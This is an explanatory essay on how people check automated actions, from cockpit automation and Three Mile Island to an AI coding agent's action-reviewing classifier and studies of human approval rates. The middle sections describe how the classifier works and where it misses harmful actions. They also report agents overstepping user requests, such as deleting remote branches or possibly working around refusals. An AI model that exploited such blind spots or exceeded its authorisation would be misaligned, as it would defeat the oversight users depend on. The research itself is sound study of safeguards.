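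Woods and Sarter ask for displays that emphasise changes as well as the current state, show what should happen next and when, and let pilots spot something abnormal at a glance, without reading and combining separate values. They want a picture of the climb or descent similar to the moving map, which shows where an aircraft is and where it is heading. The Commission of Investigation had recommended much the same after Strasbourg, because the A320's screens showed horizontal position in detail but had no vertical equivalent.

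Woods and Sarter want displays for automation that compensates silently to show when the automation is having difficulty or nearing the limit of its authority. On the 747, this might have been a bar that was less than half full while the wheel stood at 10 degrees and then visibly filled up. They don't think an alarm at a fixed threshold is enough, because designers often set the threshold so that the alarm sounds too early or too late. A sound that plays whenever the autopilot makes any correction would give the crew too much information. They prefer feedback that becomes stronger in stages.

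A pilot who can see what is wrong with the machine's plan may still be unable to change it without taking over completely. Woods and Sarter criticize this arrangement because the machine either does the whole job without the person's knowledge or hands it over when the situation is already deteriorating. Operators should be able to redirect part of the work and leave the rest to the machine. Woods and Klaus Christoffersen later called this directability. It requires an interface with controls at several levels, so that an operator can specify one decision in detail or make a general correction to the work.

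In the example of the 400 customer records, a review screen that shows the rule "card expired" makes the error observable. If the only buttons are "Continue" and "Cancel", the operator can prevent the damage only by abandoning the job. A directable system would let the operator change the rule to "contract ended" and have the system select the records again.

Making a machine more directable can also make it more confusing, though. The A320 let pilots specify a descent in two ways, which gave them more control over the autopilot but also made it possible to mistake one for the other. Woods and Sarter themselves warn that modes and options accumulate until operators can't keep track of them. Each new way to direct a machine therefore needs its own feedback.

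### Less intelligent or more so

Norman wanted machines to present feedback appropriately, but wrote that "we do not yet know how to do it". One difficulty is detecting what deserves a comment. An autopilot that corrects deviations would also have to monitor its own corrections and detect when they were becoming unusual. Norman thought any competent computer scientist could program this for a known problem, such as a wheel that keeps turning further, but nobody knew how to do it for problems in general. The other difficulty is how to tell the operator. Existing attempts either gave too little information or annoyed operators with too many comments, and there were already so many single-threshold alarms that the alarms themselves caused trouble.

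He thought the problem was that automation had reached an awkward intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over people's work, but it couldn't handle every abnormality or discuss one as a good crew would. He proposed making it either less intelligent or more so. With less intelligent automation, people would do more of the work themselves and stay aware of its state, much as the NTSB wanted the 747's captain to do by disconnecting the autopilot early. More intelligent automation would understand enough about the aircraft to recognize that tank 3 should not be draining, and enough about people to report it at a good moment.

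Removing automation would give up its benefits. Norman notes that accident rates had fallen as automation spread, and that most people credited automation with the fall. He took Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that automation helps least when the workload is highest as a sign that automation was not yet powerful enough. Woods and Sarter give a reason to be careful with that conclusion, arguing that feedback has to improve as machines gain autonomy and complexity, or there will be more surprises. A more capable autopilot would have more activity to report, and the crew would have to understand it.

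Norman's choice between less and more intelligent automation also leaves out some simple improvements to displays. Showing "-3300" instead of "-33" did not change how intelligent the A320's autopilot was, and adding a gauge of wheel deflection would not change the 747's. Designers can make such changes once they have learned from an accident what to display. The case for more intelligent automation rests on problems that nobody has anticipated, for which no designer has added a gauge.

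AI agents can describe their work in ordinary sentences, so they are closer to Norman's talking first officer than any autopilot was in 1990. But if an agent takes fifty actions and reports each one accurately, the operator may miss the sentence about the wrong expiry date.

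## Three views of what should check a machine's action: approval, recovery or a second machine

An operator can miss a report or read it after the records are gone, so something else has to check the machine's action before its effect becomes permanent. The older safeguards are requiring a person's approval and providing a way to undo the action. Developers of AI agents have recently tried using a second machine to examine actions before they run.

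### Approval before the machine acts

The scale of automation in Sheridan and Nadler's review, which has approval as one of its steps, comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people could control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Nobody could yet build a robot that would do such work alone, so Sheridan and Verplank looked at ways to divide it between a person and a computer, and described ten levels of automation. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the shortened list that later writers usually cite. The right-hand column of the table applies that list to the expired customer records.

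| Level | What the computer does | With the customer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator finds and deletes the records by hand |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | The program lists every rule that "expired" could mean |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It offers "contract ended" and "card expired" |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests "card expired" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It selects 400 records and waits for the operator to press "Delete" |
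| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | It deletes them in ten minutes unless the operator presses "Stop" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It deletes them and sends the operator a list |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It deletes them and produces the list on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | It deletes them and may or may not send a message |
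| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It deletes them whatever the operator does |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator is at lunch, for example, the deletion does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Level 5 is therefore safer when the action is the main danger. But when inaction is dangerous, a machine at level 5 will wait for a busy or incapacitated operator while the problem gets worse.

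Level 6 also depends on how long the operator has to object. The shortened list allows "a restricted time to veto". In the fuller 1978 table, as Johnson and colleagues excerpt it, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". Ten minutes is long enough for an operator at the screen but not for one who is in a meeting. Johnson and colleagues point out that the 1978 table includes functions for approving and starting an action but none for stopping one, which a veto needs.

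Aviation has its own names for these arrangements. Under management by consent, the automation works toward goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's agreement before it starts the next phase of flight or a critical procedure. Under management by exception, it does everything the flight requires unless the pilot objects. The Airbus A320, for example, uses management by consent at the end of the cruise, when it won't begin a programmed descent until the pilot takes an enabling action.

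The case for requiring consent starts from responsibility, as Billings's requirements do. It is fair to hold operators responsible only for what they had a real chance to prevent, and requiring their consent gives them that chance before harm occurs. This matters most when nobody can undo the action. Consent also keeps operators involved. A pilot who has to agree to a descent knows that the aircraft is about to descend, and may know a reason to wait that nobody has entered into the computer.

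The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred management by consent, mainly because it left them in control. More than three quarters said automation had surprised them before, which may help explain the preference. The pilots leaned more toward management by exception when time was short, when their workload was high or when the task was not critical. Giving up consent makes sense for uncritical tasks but is more worrying under a high workload, because a busy pilot is also less likely to notice an action that needs a veto. The survey measured pilots' preferences and does not establish which arrangement is safer.

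Approval is harder to define when one instruction leads to many actions. The title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later said that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. If the operator has to approve every step an AI agent takes, most of the prompts may be for harmless searches. If the operator approves only a plan, they may not notice the wrong rule behind a line that reads "identify expired records".

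A designer can also choose different levels of automation for different parts of a job. Shneiderman describes a later refinement that divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An agent could then gather and sort the records without approval but need approval to delete them. This would work only if the approval screen showed how the agent had sorted them.

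A low level of automation doesn't guarantee the person much influence, either. Johnson and colleagues observe that whoever filters the options may hold the real power if the other party can't find out what the options were. At level 3, a program that offered only "card expired" and "no recent login" would leave the operator to choose between two wrong rules. Johnson and colleagues note that an approver depends on the computer for, among other things, the proposed action, the reasoning behind it and the computer's confidence in it.

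None of this helps unless the operator reads it. An operator who approves every request without reading it has in practice moved from level 5 to level 7, except that each action still needs a click. The operator is still responsible for the outcome but no longer has much control over it.

### Recovery after the machine has acted

Jef Raskin, who created the Apple Macintosh project, thought designers could not count on people to read confirmations. Salon's *Undo me!* sets out his argument from *The Humane Interface* (2000). People form habits around anything they do repeatedly, and good interfaces benefit from this because habits are fast. But people nearly always want the action they are asked to confirm, so pressing "OK" becomes part of the command. When the action is a mistake, they press "OK" just as quickly, even if the box warns that the computer is about to erase a disk.

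A confirmation therefore slows people down without stopping their mistakes. Raskin concluded that the computer should carry out the command without asking and provide an undo that works the same way everywhere. Smith and Mosier had also seen confirmations become routine, but they still treated them as a standard precaution.

The Salon article describes how its writer had recently lost the minutes of a board meeting in this way. The writer was taking the minutes on a Palm handheld computer when a board member asked for a copy. The writer meant to choose "Beam Memo" from a menu but chose "Delete Memo". A confirmation box appeared, and the writer, thinking it was about beaming, pressed "OK" and deleted the memo.

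By Norman's account of slips, clearly displaying the action should have been enough, but the writer thought the confirmation box showed the intended command. The memo's disappearance was much harder to misread. The confirmation came while everything still seemed fine, whereas an undo would have been available once the writer knew something was wrong.

The Palm had an undo command that could reverse changes to a memo's text but not the deletion of a memo. Raskin wanted a general undo partly because people can't depend on one that works only in some places. Salon's writer, also a programmer, says a general undo is hard to build because the software has to keep track of every change that affects the user's data.

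Raskin's argument assumes that the effects of an action can be reversed. The subscription business might restore a deleted record completely, but it can't undo a subscriber's nine days without service or unsend an email saying the account has closed.

Someone also has to notice the error. Salon describes a user of the accounting program Quicken who accidentally changed the year of a credit card charge from 1999 to 1909. The charge seemed to disappear, although the account still balanced, and the user spent several hours finding out why. The article attributes the trouble to the lack of an undo feature, but undoing the latest change would have helped only if the user had noticed the error straight away. After that, a list of recent changes would have been more useful.

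Noticing a mistake is probably harder when a machine chose the action. The Salon writer was looking at the memo when it vanished, but an operator who has left an agent to tidy a database isn't looking at the 37 subscribers' records. Recovery therefore still depends on the kind of feedback Norman asked for, although it can arrive later than an approval prompt would.

### A second machine as reviewer

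Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried a different remedy for habitual approval in Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved nearly all of these requests, and some turned the prompts off. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode", in which software does most of the reviewing, the default for individual and team subscribers.

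Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day while doing other work. The alternative is a classifier, here a language model that allows or blocks each proposed action. Because it doesn't get tired, it can check the two-hundredth command as closely as the first. The user can then give more attention to the few actions that remain in doubt.

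Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design, which works roughly as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions covered by narrow rules the user has set, such as permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode sets aside broad rules that would let the agent run any code it liked, because the most dangerous commands would then skip the check.
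2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them afterwards through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
3. Most other actions go to the classifier, including system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons about it more carefully. The second pass clears most of the false alarms, but also allows a few dangerous actions that the first pass had caught.
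4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent may also ask the user for permission.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without an interface through which to ask anyone, it shuts down.

The design thus includes both older answers, relying on recovery for edits inside the project and on a person's approval when the agent is repeatedly blocked.

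The classifier checks what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on a remote server and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The classifier has instructions to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

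Users can change which servers and services the classifier trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it makes. They still exercise authority, but mostly by setting rules in advance instead of approving individual actions. For a few actions, permission given in conversation isn't enough. To send confidential data outside, for instance, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

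The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because they might persuade the classifier that a bad action was safe. It also withholds the output of the agent's tools, because a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate program scans that output and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

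Johnson and colleagues would show an approver the machine's reasoning, which Anthropic withholds. The reasoning can help a reviewer understand an unfamiliar action, but it can also make a bad action sound sensible, presumably to human reviewers too.

Withholding tool output from the classifier makes some commands harder to check. If the agent's command says to delete every customer whose card has expired, the classifier can compare this with the request to remove expired customer records. If the command contains only 400 customer numbers, the classifier can't see how the agent found them, though it might still block the command because the agent chose the targets itself. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't tell whether an agent looked up an identifier or made it up. The company has since given the classifier some facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository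 is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

A second machine is useful only if it errs rarely and in different ways from the machine it checks. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions an agent attempts is harmful, and the classifier misses a tenth of the harmful ones. If its misses are unrelated to the causes of the agent's errors, one action in 10,000 will be harmful and get through. But suppose half of the harmful actions come from a misunderstanding the classifier shares, so it misses all of those and a tenth of the rest. Then 55 percent of the harmful actions get through, or about one action in 1,800. A developer who tested the classifier only on harmful actions with other causes would still measure a miss rate of one in ten.

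The classifier could realistically share the agent's misunderstandings, because it is also a Claude model. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents the agent from arguing it into the same error, but both models could still read "expired" as referring to the card. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might take a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's history. An agent that tries such a command has probably misread the request in the same way.

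Anthropic still advises users to review changes to high-stakes infrastructure carefully themselves rather than rely on auto mode. It defends the classifier mainly by comparing it with people who approve actions by habit or have turned the prompts off.

The fallback to manual approval guards against an agent that keeps attempting actions the classifier rejects. It doesn't protect against a harmful action that the classifier allows, because only blocked actions count towards triggering it. It also returns decisions to a user who may have been doing something else for an hour, just when the agent is having repeated trouble. Woods and Sarter criticised cockpit automation for a similar late handover. Once the fallback starts, the user's protection depends largely on reading each approval prompt before answering it.

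## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

An approval prompt helps only if the person who reads it can tell when to refuse. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter tested whether pilots could do this in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001). They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents each while air traffic control sent them clearances, which are instructions to change height, speed or route. The automation proposed how to carry out each clearance, and the pilot could reject the proposal. Each descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to reject it.

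Some conflicts lay in the clearance itself. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, call these goal conflicts and give the example of a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or does the job in a way the pilot wouldn't want.

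The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback and to how hard the pilots found it to predict what the automation would do next.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a real case in which automation does more than the operator asked. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the height restrictions for the descent, because a new runway often means an approach from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the air traffic controller still expects the aircraft to meet those restrictions. Pilots often don't notice the deletion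 because they check the things they expect to change, and they don't expect this one. Similarly, an operator who makes a reasonable request to delete expired customer records has no reason to check whether the system will also delete the records of 37 other customers.

Relying on consent may also leave operators knowing less than they otherwise would. Olson recounts a 1999 simulator study in which some pilots used equipment that automatically loaded clearances into the autopilot. Those pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice the impossible "descent". When the aircraft began to climb, they responded late or in the wrong way, for example by troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed was faulty.

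Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots' low trust in the automation went with poor detection, as did high trust in air traffic control. So telling operators to be more suspicious of the machine is not an obvious remedy. The pilots also met a conflict on every descent, far more often than on a normal working day, and they might have done worse if conflicts had been rare.

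### Habituation and approval rates

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a signal after seeing it repeatedly. Security researchers have studied it for years because computers keep asking people to agree to things. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that few phone users pay attention to, or understand, the permissions an app requests at installation. People also tend to accept a consent box that looks like ones they have accepted before. But habituation doesn't make every warning useless, because a warning's design strongly affects whether it works.

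AI agents can produce approval requests faster than almost any earlier software. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97 percent.

High approval rates by themselves are little evidence that people miss dangerous actions. If five prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.5 percent of all prompts. To test whether reviewers refuse the dangerous ones, researchers need to know which prompts are dangerous.

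### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published such a test in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

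The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
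| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a refusal or a block is enough to stop a command, the two together stop 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent. The classifier alone stops 89.0 percent.

The person adds so little partly because the testers did worst on the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They refused 14.6 percent of the commands it blocked but only 5.2 percent of the dangerous ones it allowed. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. These numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that people compensate for a classifier's misses. Some dangerous commands may be hard for both people and classifiers to recognize.

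The result depends much more on whether a person can overrule the classifier's block. If people could, and they approved the same commands as in the study, only the 137 commands that both the person and the classifier rejected would be stopped, and detection would drop to 13 percent. The true figure should be higher, because people would presumably look harder at a command that a classifier had just blocked, but the study didn't test that arrangement. The arrangement matters because auto mode sometimes refers blocked actions back to the user.

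Suppose an agent produces 1,000 prompts during a project, five of them dangerous. On average, about 4.3 of the five would run with a person as the only check, 0.55 with the classifier alone, and 0.52 with both. Adding a person who reads all 1,000 prompts to the classifier would therefore prevent another 0.03 dangerous commands, or about one for every 35,000 prompts.

Testers also did worse as their sessions went on. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In the example above, a person would let through, on average, 4.2 of the five dangerous commands at the early rate and 4.8 at the late rate.

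Habituation could explain this decline, but so could tiredness, or a difference between testers if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. The decline within a session explains only a small part of the misses, because even fresh testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts with them from other software, or they may not have recognised the danger, and more frequent breaks would do little about either problem.

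### Reasons for caution

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify a change in its default settings. The gap between 14 and 89 percent is too large for favourable rounding to explain, but the choice of commands could have affected it a great deal. A classifier that compares each action with the user's request can probably catch a clearly dangerous command easily when it appears in the middle of an unrelated task, but an agent that slightly oversteps a vague instruction is harder to catch.

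Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real actions of that harder kind, and it missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so people working on their own projects do catch some dangerous actions, but the collection can't show how many they miss.

The testers also weren't working in their own code. Someone about to lose a customer database has more reason to read the prompt than someone paid to finish a session. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger. I would expect owners to do better than 13.6 percent, but the study doesn't show by how much.

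Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a language model to grade the harm in each. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but the users chose their own mode. People who work on live databases may prefer manual approval because their work is risky, which would raise its figure even if approval helped. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

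A detection rate needs to be read alongside the rate of false blocks, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. The August article gives no rate of false blocks for the testers or the classifier. In the earlier tests, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 4 of the 995 harmless commands in the example and correctly block 4 or 5 dangerous ones, so nearly half of its blocks would be mistaken. Those mistakes are tolerable if the agent finds another way, as it usually does, but they would be a more serious problem if each block interrupted the operator's other work.

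### Why people reject plans but not prompts

Anthropic reports that users who approve 97 percent of prompts reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents. This is good evidence that people don't approve everything an agent shows them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want. To judge a single command, they have to work out what it does and how that relates to the task.

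But a user may reject a plan because it is too elaborate or uses the wrong software library, not because it is dangerous. The pilots' results also suggest that reviewing a plan has limits, because a plan mostly exposes conflicts about the goal, and pilots had more trouble with how the automation carried a goal out.

Some prompts also give users very little information. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files and judged that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). In one example, a user asked an agent to replace a word in a file, and the prompt displayed a dense one-line script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The prompt also included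 an option to stop asking about the editing program in future.

Public reports can't show how often approval stops a dangerous action, because people don't report the deletions they refused. They do show that attention alone isn't enough, since even a careful reader of that script would have had to know the commands in it.

### What a better approval screen adds

Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information would help. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The request shows the correct recipient and an ordinary file name, but not that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

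The experiment had 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions, for 960 in all. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | Harmless requests approved, of 120 | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
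| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of events in time order | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by 37 from the first screen to the last, while harmless approvals fell by 7. The extra evidence helped people tell unsafe requests from harmless ones and didn't just make them refuse more. But the median decision took twice as long with the last screen as with the first, and participants rated the work as considerably more demanding.

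Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of organisation. After adjusting for the type and length of task and other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate that organisation cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so organisation may not have improved safety. It probably saved about five seconds per decision.

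The organised screen did not help participants catch violations that depended on several earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 with each screen. A single sentence about the combined effect may be too short to explain how a file moved through those steps.

Even with the plainest screen, participants refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but these volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done and saw one unsafe request in a whole session. This suggests people miss dangerous commands at work partly because they are busy and don't expect one. The rates in the table are therefore probably better than they would be in everyday use, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge.

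If we take the rates at face value, a person reviewing the 1,000 prompts on the plainest screen would spend about four and a half hours and approve, on average, 2.75 of the five dangerous ones. The organised screen would reduce the dangerous approvals to 1.2, but the review would take more than nine hours and the person would refuse about 141 harmless requests instead of 83. Few operators would put up with this for long, so a detailed screen makes more sense for a handful of decisions, such as those about irreversible actions.

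### What experienced users do instead

Many users have stopped approving actions one at a time. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Without a classifier, those sessions would have no check at all, so the poor performance of human reviewers hardly matters there.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

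Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. This is plausible and resembles management by exception in aviation. However, people who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with it from the start, and some of the change may only reflect users finding a setting they prefer.

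The interruptions also don't show that experienced users catch dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Half of the agent's work steps last less than about 45 seconds, so a user who checks once a minute may be too late to stop a deletion.

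People can only interrupt an agent if they notice that something is wrong, which is hard when the work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily spotted the fault when a check visibly failed, but when the checks passed they often missed it while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic tests, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it. The faults were all in finished code, so the study did not test whether people catch dangerous commands.

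### How developers make permission decisions

Developers' accounts help explain why attention varies so much. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, nearly 48 percent said they read requests carefully, about 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

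About 77 percent of respondents look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it can miss dangerous actions that look routine. For example, a command to delete 400 records wouldn't seem unexpected to someone who had just asked for 400 deletions.

These answers are self-reported, so some of the 48 percent who say they read carefully may only think they do. Careful readers can also miss a problem, so it could be true both that many developers say they read and that few testers caught a planted command.

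People can't always tell whether a refusal has worked, either. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the work. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Salerno and colleagues recommend that interfaces let people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. They also advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect only tiredness or a deadline.

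People could instead write their rules in advance, while they are calm. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than approval of each action or review by a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the action came up, and they then approved most of the overreaching actions. Advance rules therefore help only if people are willing to make the hard decisions when they write them.

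### A trial that would settle the question

The existing studies leave open whether developers would catch dangerous actions in their own projects, where such actions are rare and mistakes are costly. A randomised trial could find out. It would assign developers to one of four arrangements for several weeks of their normal work:

- a person approves each action on an ordinary prompt;
- a classifier reviews each action alone;
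- a classifier reviews each action, and a person then approves whatever it allows;
- a classifier settles the clear cases, and a person sees only the doubtful ones, on a screen that shows the original instruction and the combined effect.

The researchers would plant dangerous actions at a realistic rate, perhaps five in 1,000, and intercept them before they ran. The planted actions should arise from the task, like a deletion with a slightly wrong filter, because an absurd command tests only whether people are paying any attention. Developers would have to consent in advance without knowing when the planted actions would appear. An organisation that doesn't sell agents should choose the actions and publish its analysis plan beforehand. It should measure the dangerous actions stopped, the harmless actions refused and the working time lost.

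Such a trial is feasible. Suppose people in the fourth arrangement caught half of what the classifier missed, raising detection from 89 to 94.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, the researchers would need about 390 planted actions in each group. At five planted actions per 1,000 prompts, each group would need 78,000 prompts, or roughly 80 developers generating 1,000 each. These numbers would rise somewhat because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

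If developers with ordinary prompts caught most of the planted actions, Anthropic's low figure would be due in large part to testers having nothing at stake. If they caught few, and the third arrangement did no better than the classifier alone, there would be little reason to keep asking people to approve every action. If the fourth arrangement did clearly better, that would justify keeping a person to review the doubtful cases, with enough time and evidence to judge them.

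## How much feedback can an operator use?

A person judging a doubtful action needs information about it, but everything added to a screen is one more thing to read. On 28 March 1979, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lacked a fact they needed, the position of a valve, while more alarms were sounding than anyone could follow.

### The lamp and the valve

At about four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and its pressure rose, so a relief valve opened, as designed, to let some of the water escape. The reactor shut down within seconds and the pressure fell. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A lamp in the control room showed that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.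 It leaked for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes, and the water level eventually fell below the top of the reactor core, which overheated.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators relied on the lamp and did not heed other signs of a leak. The Commission also reports that the plant added the lamp only after the valve stuck open a year before the accident, so the lamp was an attempt to supply missing feedback. It normally gave the right impression because the valve closed when it received the signal. It was misleading only when the valve stuck, the failure it was meant to reveal.

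Another sign was the temperature of the pipe below the valve. An emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and the shift supervisor recalled readings of about 230°F. The readings were correct, but the pipe usually ran close to 200°F because of a small leak, and he assumed, reasonably but wrongly, that it was still cooling down after the valve had briefly opened.

The first lesson is that operators need to see the actual state of the equipment, not just the command sent to it. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission called for control rooms to show the position of these valves, according to its *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes sensors that detect an open valve by the noise of steam flowing through it. In tests on six types of valve, the noise level was 100 to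 1,000 times higher with the valve open than with it shut. Because the sensor responds to escaping steam, it would still indicate a leak after the control system had sent the signal to close.

An AI agent's interface can have the same fault as the lamp. If the message "400 records deleted" comes from the agent's list of commands, it shows only what the agent tried to do. A fresh query of the database would show which records are still there.

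A better lamp would probably have shortened the accident, but it would not have corrected everything the crew misunderstood. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the tank whose level the operators were watching, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. They had been trained to avoid filling the system completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The commission blamed the control room, training, confusing procedures and a failure to pass on earlier warnings.

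### Too many alarms

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator, Craig Faust, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave the crew no useful information.

The second lesson is to rank what the interface shows. The President's Commission also describes readings that needed combining. The panel displayed the cooling water's pressure and temperature, but nothing directly indicated that together they meant the water was turning into steam. Water's boiling point depends on its pressure, so operators needed both readings to recognize this. The commission thought a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage.

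Engineers in the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, call an unmanageable burst of alarms an alarm flood. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects limits from two standards bodies, IEC and ISA, and from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users. The document gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

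| Measure, per operator | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, with the plant stable | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
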